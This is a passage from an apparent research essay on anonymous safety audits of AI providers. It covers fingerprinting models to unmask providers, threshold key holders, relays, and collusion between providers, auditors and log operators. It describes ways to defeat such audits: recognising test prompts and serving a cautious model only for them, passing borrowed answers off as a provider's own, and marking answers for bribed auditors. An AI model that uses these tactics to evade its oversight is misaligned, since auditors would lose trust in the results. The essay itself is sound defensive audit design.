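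These methods work less well on models they weren't trained on. The accuracy of Pasquini and colleagues' method fell to 81% for models left out of training, even when it had samples of those models' answers to compare against. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace modified models back to their originals, the right original ranked first in only 5 of 22 cases. But an auditor with 12 known candidates could buy fresh answers from all of them every quarter and retrain, so providers shouldn't rely on this weakness.

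### The model and the company

Recognising a model doesn't always identify the company that serves it, because several companies may host the same open-weight model. To measure how much hosts differ, Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten requests in four languages. One request was to name a random number from 1 to 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and in English Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47.

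Bruckner checks whether a service runs the model it claims by comparing the service's answers with a reference sample. With all 40 combinations of request and language, and a threshold that made the two error rates equal, the test failed 7.3% of honest services and passed 7.3% of false ones. Both rates rose to 10.6% with eight combinations and 23.3% with one. Identifying a model's family without a claim to check was harder, and the method was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The study left out models that always reason before answering, so it doesn't cover some of the services an audit would want to test.

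Bruckner's distance between two sets of answers runs from 0 to 1. The median was 0.140 for two samples of the same model, 0.227 for one model at two hosts, and 0.463 for different models. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two hosts of one model, the answers differed enough to look as if they came from different models. If five of the 12 providers served the same open-weight model, recognising it would leave five candidates, but small differences between hosts might narrow the list further.

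The fingerprint can also point to the wrong company. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was indistinguishable from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. An auditor who relied on the fingerprint might blame Alibaba for Writer's answers. This mistake is less likely with closed frontier models, because usually only the developer and a few cloud partners serve them.

### How much anonymity is left

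Uncertainty about the provider can be measured in bits. With n equally likely candidates, it is log₂(n) bits, so 12 providers give 3.58 bits. Evidence that rules out all but two reduces it to one bit, and evidence that identifies the provider with certainty reduces it to zero.

A group of six frontier companies would start with only 2.58 bits of uncertainty about which company gave the answers. Doubling a group adds one bit, and only if the new members could plausibly have produced the answers. For example, adding six small hosts of open-weight models would do little to hide a frontier company, because none of them can serve its model. Identifying the company behind one pile of answers also rules that company out for all the other piles.

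Linking makes weak clues add up. If the answers in a pile are independent, the evidence for company A over another company B is

log₂[P(answer 1 from A)/P(answer 1 from B)] + log₂[P(answer 2 from A)/P(answer 2 from B)] + …

Suppose A's model uses a certain phrase in 30% of its answers and each of the other 11 models uses it in 20%. Seeing the phrase in one answer raises the probability that A wrote it from 8.3% to only 12%. But each answer from A adds 0.04 bits of evidence on average, so about 250 linked answers would typically make an auditor 99% sure. In 1,000 answers from A, the phrase would appear about 300 times, almost eight standard deviations above the 200 expected from any other model. Real answers aren't fully independent, so the auditor would need somewhat more of them, but could also look for many phrases at once.

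### Whether the prompts reveal the auditor

Providers can also recognise tests by the way the auditor asks questions. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* studies an attacker who has old conversations from named users and tries to match new anonymous ones to them. When false matches were allowed for 10% of the users who had no old conversations, the attacker correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of the roughly 30 known users of coding assistants. In a set of general chats with 500 to 1,500 known users, the figure was at most about 10%.

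Rewriting the prompts with software made little difference. The attacker could also group anonymous conversations by author much better than chance, so one recognised test might expose others. An auditor probably resembles the coders more than the general users, because it keeps returning to the same few subjects. Matching worked less well with older conversations, so it would help to hire new question writers regularly and never test under the auditor's own name.

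### What the defences hide and what they cost

The relay can hide account names, catalogue pages and company-specific error messages, as well as network addresses. But an auditor using the relay can't tell whether a failed request was the provider's fault or the relay's, and can't test features that exist only in a company's own app. The relay may also have to limit prompt length, because an auditor could find a model's input limit by sending longer and longer prompts. The audit then couldn't test how models handle very long documents.

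Delivering answers in weekly batches hides response times and short outages, so the auditor can't measure speed or reliability. It also limits follow-up questions to at most 13 exchanges a quarter. A one-hour delay would allow normal conversations and still hide response times, but it wouldn't hide a day-long outage.

Removing the word-piece counts blocks Xi's Stage 2. It also stops the auditor from checking bills or seeing how much reasoning a model did. The auditor can recover some of this information from the answers. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that sends the same kind of puzzle to a service twice, in random order, once at the reasoning level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. If the service secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, so the paid level has only a 0.8% chance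 of winning seven times in a row. The test could certify honest service for 20 of 27 models, and it suits an anonymous audit because it uses only scores.

Changing the text itself costs more. Sun and colleagues tested several changes, retraining the classifier each time:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for plain text | 96.3% | 91.4% | The formatting customers see |
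| Ask for one paragraph of at most 100 words | 96.3% | 93.0% | Long instructions, which may be the dangerous ones |
| Paraphrase with another model | About 97% | 91.4% | Exact wording and tone |
| Translate into Chinese | About 97% | 91.8% | Exact wording and tone |
| Summarise in one paragraph | About 97% | 58.1% | The details that decide whether instructions work |

The first two rows are for four small open-weight models, and the rest are for the five chat models. Only summarizing the answers made the provider much harder to guess, and linking answers from the same company would undo most of that effect. If 58% of the guesses about each company's answers were right and the errors were independent, the most common guess across 1,000 linked answers from one company would almost always be correct.

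Paraphrasing also prevents the auditor from checking the token against the paraphrased answer, because the provider signed the original. Someone who has seen both versions would have to confirm that the paraphrasing model hadn't removed or added a dangerous step.

An audit could use multiple-choice questions instead, since the answers would not reveal a model's writing style. Bruckner's results suggest that even one-word answers can identify a model, although he chose questions that models tend to answer differently. The larger problem is that a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would write usable instructions for a weapon.

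A more promising fixed format would standardise only the refusals. A separate reviewer could replace each one with the word "refused". When Pasquini and colleagues replaced refusals and answers in which a model named itself, their accuracy at identifying models fell by more than half. It recovered when they switched to other kinds of question, but an auditor whose test plan is already in the log can't switch. If a provider refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, the auditor would see only ten of its answers in full. The safest providers would therefore get the most protection, and the auditor would still see every answer that might break the rules. However, the reviewer would decide what counts as a refusal, and a polite refusal can contain dangerous hints.

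The audit could also divide the answers among five auditors, giving each one 200 answers from every provider under a different set of tags. Each auditor would have less material for recognising a provider, but a good classifier needs only one answer. The split would also weaken the audit, because a provider at twice the permitted rate of dangerous answers would stand out by only 1.4 standard deviations instead of 3.2. Combining the auditors' results for one provider would mean linking its five tags, which would link all 1,000 of its answers again.

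### Whether partial anonymity is worth having

None of these defences would stop a determined auditor from identifying most frontier companies. Anonymity may still reduce casual bias, because an auditor who would unconsciously go easier on a familiar name probably won't train a classifier to identify the provider, and the audit contract could forbid it. But people who use these models every day may recognise some of them without trying, and it isn't clear how often that happens.

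An experiment could settle this by using human graders to repeat Pardasani and Singh's comparison of blind and named scores. Labelling some answers with the wrong company's name would separate the effect of a company's reputation from the quality of its answers. After scoring each unnamed answer, graders would also guess which of the 12 companies wrote it. If they were right much more often than one time in 12, and scored the companies they recognised as leniently as when they saw the names, hiding the names would achieve little. If hiding the names removed most of the bias, partial anonymity would be worthwhile even though a classifier could defeat it.

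The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose a name shifts scores by two points out of 100, and the difference between two scores for the same answer has a standard deviation of 20 points. Graders would need to score about 800 answers both with and without the name to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

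## Collusion: what each coalition can do

A provider that wants a friendly auditor to recognise its answers doesn't have to rely on style. It can work out its tag for the quarter and send it to the auditor before the first test. No signature scheme can prevent this, because the two of them aren't breaking anything. Other coalitions can defeat other parts of the audit:

| Coalition | What it breaks | What prevents it |
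|---|---|---|
| Three or more openers | Anonymity | At least three of the five openers are honest |
| Issuer with openers | Opening: a fake member's tokens lead to no real culprit | A public register and an outside check of who owns each member |
| Relay with auditor | Anonymity | An honest relay, or two relays that don't cooperate |
| Relay with provider | Secrecy of the tests | A relay whose operator can't tell which prompts are tests |
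| Log operator with provider | The complete record | Receipts, enough honest witnesses, and somebody willing to complain |
| Providers with each other | The anonymity of the rest, and the link between a credential and one company | Deposits and the relay's records |
| Auditors with each other | The verdicts | Independent auditors and second readings |
| Auditor with provider | The verdicts | No cryptographic assumption; random assignment and second readings limit the damage |

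### How many openers should have to agree

Three corrupt openers can identify the provider behind any token without leaving a trace. They can also protect a guilty provider by refusing to open its token, since the other two openers can't open it without them. With a higher threshold, more openers must collude to open a token secretly, but fewer are needed to block an opening.

Suppose each of the five openers is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least j of them are corrupt is the sum of

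C(5, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(5−i)

for i from j to 5, where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i openers from five. With a threshold of t, a wrongful opening takes t corrupt openers, and blocking a justified one takes 6 − t.

| Threshold | Chance of a wrongful opening | Chance of blocking a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |

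The 10% figure is only illustrative, but a threshold of three balances the risk of a secret opening against the risk of a refusal whatever the figure. There is a reasonable case for four, because a secret opening leaves no evidence, while a refusal appears in the log and a court may be able to overrule it. With a threshold of four, however, two openers who were ill or had lost their keys could hold up a case.

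The table's figures also hold only if each opener becomes corrupt independently of the others. Suppose three of them are in one country, and its government has a 5% chance of forcing all three to cooperate. Even if each opener's overall chance of being corrupt stays at 10%, the chance of a wrongful opening at a threshold of three rises from 0.86% to about 5.3%. If only two openers are in that country, the chance is about 1.8%. If one event would corrupt all five, such as pressure from a fund that pays all their salaries, the chance is 10% at any threshold.

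So no employer, funder or government should have power over more than two of the five key holders. No more than two should use the same software either, because a flaw in a program that all five use could leak every share of the key at once.

### The issuer and the openers

Even the issuer and all five openers together can't frame a provider, because every signature requires the secret s, which never leaves the provider. But they can shield a guilty provider by giving it an identity that can't be traced to anyone.

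The issuer could make an extra credential for a value of S that isn't in the register. The provider would use this credential instead of its own, so the auditor would still see 12 tags. Three honest openers would expose the fake as soon as they decrypted one of its tokens, so the issuer needs at least three openers who will refuse to decrypt them.

A shell company with genuine documents would work better, because even honest openers would name a company with nothing to lose. The ownership check that guards against subsidiaries would also help here, but someone other than the issuer should carry it out.

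### The party in the middle

The relay's operator can see which network address each answer came from, so an operator who colludes with the auditor can identify all 12 providers without any opener. If the relay is also corrupt with probability 0.1, the chance that someone can improperly identify the providers is 10.8% with an opening threshold of three. Raising the threshold to four lowers this only to 10.0%, because most of the risk comes from the relay.

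Commercial routers, which pass customers' requests on to AI companies, show that this kind of middleman sometimes cheats. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, and 17 touched cloud credentials planted as bait. Two used triggers to evade detection, so a limited number of tests might have missed them. Most of the routers tested were free services from public communities, so the rates are weak evidence about a relay that a regulator has vetted.

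The audit's signatures already stop some of this. *VeriRouter* (2026) lists three ways a router can cheat: choosing a model it shouldn't, rewriting the request, and altering the answer. A customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the router or the model is at fault. The audit's signed hashes would expose a changed prompt or answer. A relay that sent prompts to the wrong provider would leave one provider with too many prompts and another with too few.

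Signatures don't limit what the relay sees, though. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that handles customers' text inside an enclave, the sealed hardware described earlier. This takes 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds per request. The attacks from Liu and colleagues' study all worked on an ordinary router and failed on the sealed one. But the operator still sees which provider it contacted, the network address, the timing, and the length of each request and answer.

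That is tolerable for customers who want to hide their prompts, but the audit has to hide the provider's name. The operator could tell the auditor that a certain company had sent an answer of 2,317 bytes, and the auditor could look for an answer of that length. To prevent this, the relay would have to pad all answers to standard lengths as well as deliver them in batches.

Two successive relays would protect the provider's name better. Each provider would encrypt its answer for the auditor, then encrypt the result again for the second relay. The first relay would see the provider's address but only encrypted text. The second would remove the outer layer of encryption and shuffle the batch without seeing any provider's address. The auditor would then have to corrupt both relays, which has a 1% chance if the chance for each is 10% and the two are independent. But neither relay could read the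 answers, so neither could delete those in which a model names its maker.

A relay can also collude with a provider by telling it which prompts are tests, so that the provider can use its cautious model only for those. Sealing the relay would help if it also carried plenty of ordinary traffic, because the operator couldn't tell the tests from the rest. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone can't solve dishonest routing, and that defences also have to suit the incentives of everyone involved. An audit relay should at least not depend on the providers for income.

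### The log operator and a provider

A log operator could help a provider by leaving the request to open its token out of the log. Outside witnesses make it hard for the operator to show different readers different logs, and receipts prove that the operator accepted an entry. But a receipt is useful only if its holder complains that the entry is missing, and the holder may be part of the collusion.

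*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes this problem at cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange publishes a commitment to all its customers' balances and proves their total, and each customer can check that their own balance is included. An exchange that owes more than it has can make a private deal with a customer, Alice. It records her balance as zero and promises her priority when she withdraws, and she agrees not to check.

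Alice risks almost nothing. If she starts to doubt the exchange, she can check after all and complain as a victim. If someone discovers the deal, she can say she forgot to check. Earlier work argued that the system was safe even if only 0.05% of customers checked their balances, but that assumes they check independently and at random. An exchange may be able to predict who will check, and customers who have made a deal won't check.

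An audit log has far fewer readers than an exchange has customers, so a provider would know whom to approach. It could pay the auditor not to notice that 130 verdicts were missing, and the auditor could later call it an oversight. For exchanges, Mohamed and Karame require the customer's signature on every change to a balance, which auditors can verify without the customer's help. Similarly, the auditor could sign a weekly count of the entries it had submitted, and the witnesses could refuse any batch without one. The provider and auditor could still collude, but the auditor would have to sign a false count and couldn't blame the operator afterwards.

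### Providers that pool or lend credentials

Providers that claim their own tags, publicly or in private, expose the others by elimination. If ten of twelve providers compare tags, each remaining tag has only two possible owners.

Lending a credential is a different kind of abuse. Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues call presenting a credential on another person's behalf a proof proxy attack. The signature proves only that somebody who knew s took part. Secure hardware could stop a provider from copying s, but not from signing whatever another company sent it.

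In the audit, a large provider could pay a small one to swap credentials for the quarter. Each would sign 1,000 answers under the other's tag, so both piles would be the right size. When the openers decrypted a token from the pile with 140 dangerous answers, they would correctly identify the credential's owner, but the other provider would be responsible for the answers. Unlike a false confession, the swap involves no forged proof.

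The relay's records would contradict the result, because the answers came from the large company's address. If providers also signed every answer with their ordinary company keys, as in the late-signing arrangement, the relay could prove that the large company sent them. The openers should therefore ask the relay to confirm the name before anyone publishes it. A large deposit also makes lending expensive, since the lender would lose it because of the borrower's answers, though the borrower could offer to cover the loss.

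Providers can also lend each other answers. A provider that recognised a test could forward the prompt to a competitor's safer model and sign the reply as its own. Mohamed and Karame mention a similar trick, in which an exchange borrows assets shortly before its monthly audit. The provider's credential is genuine, so only hidden tests or a comparison with its public service could expose the borrowed answer.

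### Auditors with each other

Several auditors can outvote a dishonest one, but only if most of them are honest and reasonably accurate. TRUST, the framework for auditing reasoning traces, is the most developed example of this approach.

In the 2026 version, Huang and colleagues have auditors deposit tokens as a stake. The system draws a panel at random for each segment of a trace, and both an auditor's chance of selection and the weight of its vote are proportional to its stake. A segment passes if at least 66% of the weighted vote approves it. An audit of AI companies shouldn't copy this design, because the companies could easily outspend other auditors by funding friendly ones.

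Huang and colleagues give an example with five human auditors, where at least four have to vote correctly. Honest auditors are wrong 30% of the time, and each seat has a 10% chance of being malicious and always voting wrongly. A seat is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance that at least four of the five are right is

5 · 0.63⁴ · 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.39.

The paper prints 0.847, which its own formula doesn't give. The table uses the same formula for other cases:

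| Malicious seats | One seat is right | At least four of five are right | At least three of five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 53% | 84% |
| 10% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| 30% | 49% | 18% | 48% |

If 10% of seats are malicious and the quorum is four, such panels would reject about 610 of a provider's 1,000 answers even if all 1,000 were harmless.

When 30% of participants are malicious, the level TRUST claims to tolerate, a human seat is right only 49% of the time, so adding seats makes a majority vote less accurate. The claim can still hold for a whole trace, because TRUST sends only 5–10% of segments to humans. Software checks 60–70% of segments and language models check the rest, and the analysis assumes that neither is ever malicious. An audit for dangerous answers lacks this protection, because nearly every verdict requires judgement. The stated guarantee also covers only valid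 traces that fail, while the greater risk in a safety audit is bad answers that pass.

The experiment in the 2025 version doesn't test the 30% claim either. Huang and colleagues took 200 annotated reasoning traces and flipped up to 20% of the votes on their segments:

| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
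| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 60.5% |

In the TRUST paper's own figures, TRUST's lead over majority voting shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0 as more votes were corrupted, because TRUST lost 9.0 points and majority voting lost 7.3. The paper's text claims the opposite, that TRUST degrades more gracefully and its lead grows. TRUST's result at 20% corrupt votes also varied by 3.8 points either way, so even the 2.0-point lead is uncertain.

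Real colluders would also be more selective. To bring the guilty provider in the example down to the limit, they would need to change only 130 of the 12,000 verdicts (1.1%), which would barely affect the audit's overall accuracy.

TRUST is also designed to make dishonesty unprofitable. In its worked example, an honest auditor earns three units per segment on average, and an auditor who always votes wrongly loses four. This example leaves out bribes, and an AI company could easily pay more than four units. The system counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus, so a coalition that controlled the consensus would collect the rewards while honest auditors paid the penalties.

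Commitments don't prevent collusion, because auditors can agree on their votes before they commit. AI judges may also make the same errors without colluding. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper on correlated errors in panels of AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors, and suggest drawing auditors from different model families.

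### An auditor and a provider

A provider's most useful accomplice is a friendly auditor, because clearing a guilty provider produces no complaint, so nobody checks the result. False accusations do get checked, since the openers read the answers and can refuse to name anyone.

Election designers have a related problem with people who sell their votes. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls a voting system receipt-free if a voter can't prove how she voted, even if she colludes with the buyer and breaks the protocol to produce a proof. Coercion resistance goes further and, according to *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026), lets voters defy a coercer's instructions without the coercer being able to tell. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) says this usually requires a way to cast fake votes that satisfy the coercer but don't count.

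Neither coercion resistance nor receipt-freeness would help much here. Coercion resistance protects people who want to disobey, but the provider is a willing partner. Receipt-freeness works because the buyer and the voter have different interests. The voter could take the money and vote as she liked, and as *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) explains, the buyer can't trust a receipt that she might have faked. But a provider has no reason to give a friendly auditor the wrong tag, since the auditor would then go easy on a competitor, so the auditor can believe the provider without proof.

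For the same reason, making signatures impossible to claim wouldn't be enough. Park and Sealfon (2019), in *It wasn't me! Repudiability and (Un)claimability of Ring Signatures*, construct ring signatures whose signer can't convincingly prove that it signed. Such signatures would stop a company from advertising an unusually good score, but not from tipping off an auditor in private. They also conflict with the audit's tags, because a tag's owner can always claim it.

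Park and Sealfon also consider signatures that a non-signer can prove it didn't make. A provider can likewise prove that one of the audit's tags isn't its own. If news of a very bad pile got out, customers might ask every provider for such a proof, and the one that couldn't supply it would stand out before any opener had acted.

Even without tags, a provider could mark its answers. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes "Italian" attacks on elections with long ballots, in which a coercer tells a voter to mark the ballot in a distinctive pattern, then looks for that pattern in the published results. An AI model's answers leave much more room for this, since a provider could agree to use a certain phrase. It could also hide the mark in the signature. Signing uses random numbers, so the provider could sign an answer repeatedly until the token began with a zero byte, which would take about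 256 attempts on average.

*Risk-Limiting Tallies* leaves some ballots unpublished so that a voter can claim that the ballot they were told to cast is among them. This helps only a voter who is reluctant to comply, whereas a provider willing to collude can still mark every answer.

If the audit can't keep a provider from identifying itself, it can still limit how a friendly auditor uses that information. The relay could withhold the tokens until the auditors had committed to their scores. The auditors would score answers one at a time, in random order, and sort them by tag only afterwards. The relay couldn't change an answer in the meantime, because the token would no longer match it. A leaked tag or a mark in the signature would then be useless during scoring, but a phrase in the text of an answer could still identify the provider.

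Random assignment limits the damage from phrases. Suppose there are 15 auditors, and the guilty provider has bribed three of them to pass all its answers:

| Who scores the answers | Result for the provider with 140 dangerous answers | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| One random auditor per pile | 20% chance of escaping | 12,000 |
| Majority of three random auditors per pile | 8.1% chance of escaping | 36,000 |
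| Majority of five random auditors per pile | 2.2% chance of escaping | 60,000 |
| One random auditor for each answer | About 112 dangerous answers still count | 12,000 |

Assigning each answer separately is the best of these options. It needs no extra reading, and adding up the scores for each tag loses no statistical power. A provider with 140 dangerous answers would have to bribe about 14 of the 15 auditors to get down to the limit of ten. With three bribes, a provider with 16 dangerous answers would escape only about 8% of the time, but one with 12 would escape more than half the time, so bribery would remain a problem in close cases.

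The assignment has to come from a public source of randomness, after the answers have arrived. Otherwise the provider could arrange for its worst answers to go to participants colluding with it.

Planted answers of known quality can catch lazy auditors but not bribed ones. The 2025 version of TRUST proposes adding segments with known errors, at three levels of difficulty, to catch auditors who approve everything without reading it. Approving everything can pay in such a system because 70–85% of segments are correct. Honest auditors approve fewer of the harder segments, while lazy ones approve about the same share at every level. A bribed auditor would score the planted answers honestly, because they wouldn't contain the agreed phrase.

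Second readings of real answers avoid this problem, since a copy of an answer still contains the phrase. If the three bribed auditors clear 28 dangerous answers and other auditors reread a random 10% of all answers, they have a 95% chance of rereading at least one of the 28. A single disagreement proves little, because honest readers disagree too. But once the tags are public, anyone can check whether an auditor's disagreements are spread over all 12 piles or mostly in one.

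However, tags change every quarter, so nobody could see that an auditor had been slightly lenient towards the same company for five years, a pattern that would be visible if auditors were named. Anonymity removes some of the temptation to be biased, but it also makes some bribery harder to detect.

A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these measures can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that auditors chosen and paid by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year they also paid these auditors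 a bonus for accuracy. The auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. The auditors knew which factories they were visiting, and better incentives made them more honest without any anonymity. This suggests that AI audit schemes should change how they assign and pay auditors, whether or not they hide names. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise calls for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

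### Who has to stay honest

*Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (2021) shows that, under realistic assumptions, it is impossible to identify every misbehaving party when several can deviate from a protocol, whether or not they coordinate. The designers of an audit therefore can't rely on punishment alone, and have to specify in advance which parties must be honest.

| Property | Smallest set that must stay honest |
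|---|---|
| Anonymity | Three of the five openers, the relay (or one of two relays), and at least one other provider |
| Linking within a quarter | The issuer, which must give each corporate group only one credential |
| Opening | Three openers who are willing to act, the issuer, and the relay if providers might swap credentials |
| No framing | Only the accused provider, which must keep its own secret |
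| Complete record | Three of five witnesses, if readers require four signatures, and one holder of a receipt for any missing entry |
| Secret tests | The relay and everyone who sees the prompts beforehand |
| Fair verdicts | About two of 15 auditors for a provider with 140 dangerous answers; nearly all of them for one with 12 |

These requirements apply to the signatures and the organisations. Anonymity also requires that the answers don't reveal the provider. The relay and the issuer are the hardest to replace because each does its job alone, while the openers' and witnesses' jobs are each split among several parties. A second relay or a distributed issuer like SyRA's would help.

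One organisation could fill more than one role to save money. An opener could also be a witness, since witnesses see nothing secret. But the relay should share no owner, funder or staff with an auditor, because together the two can name every provider without asking the openers.
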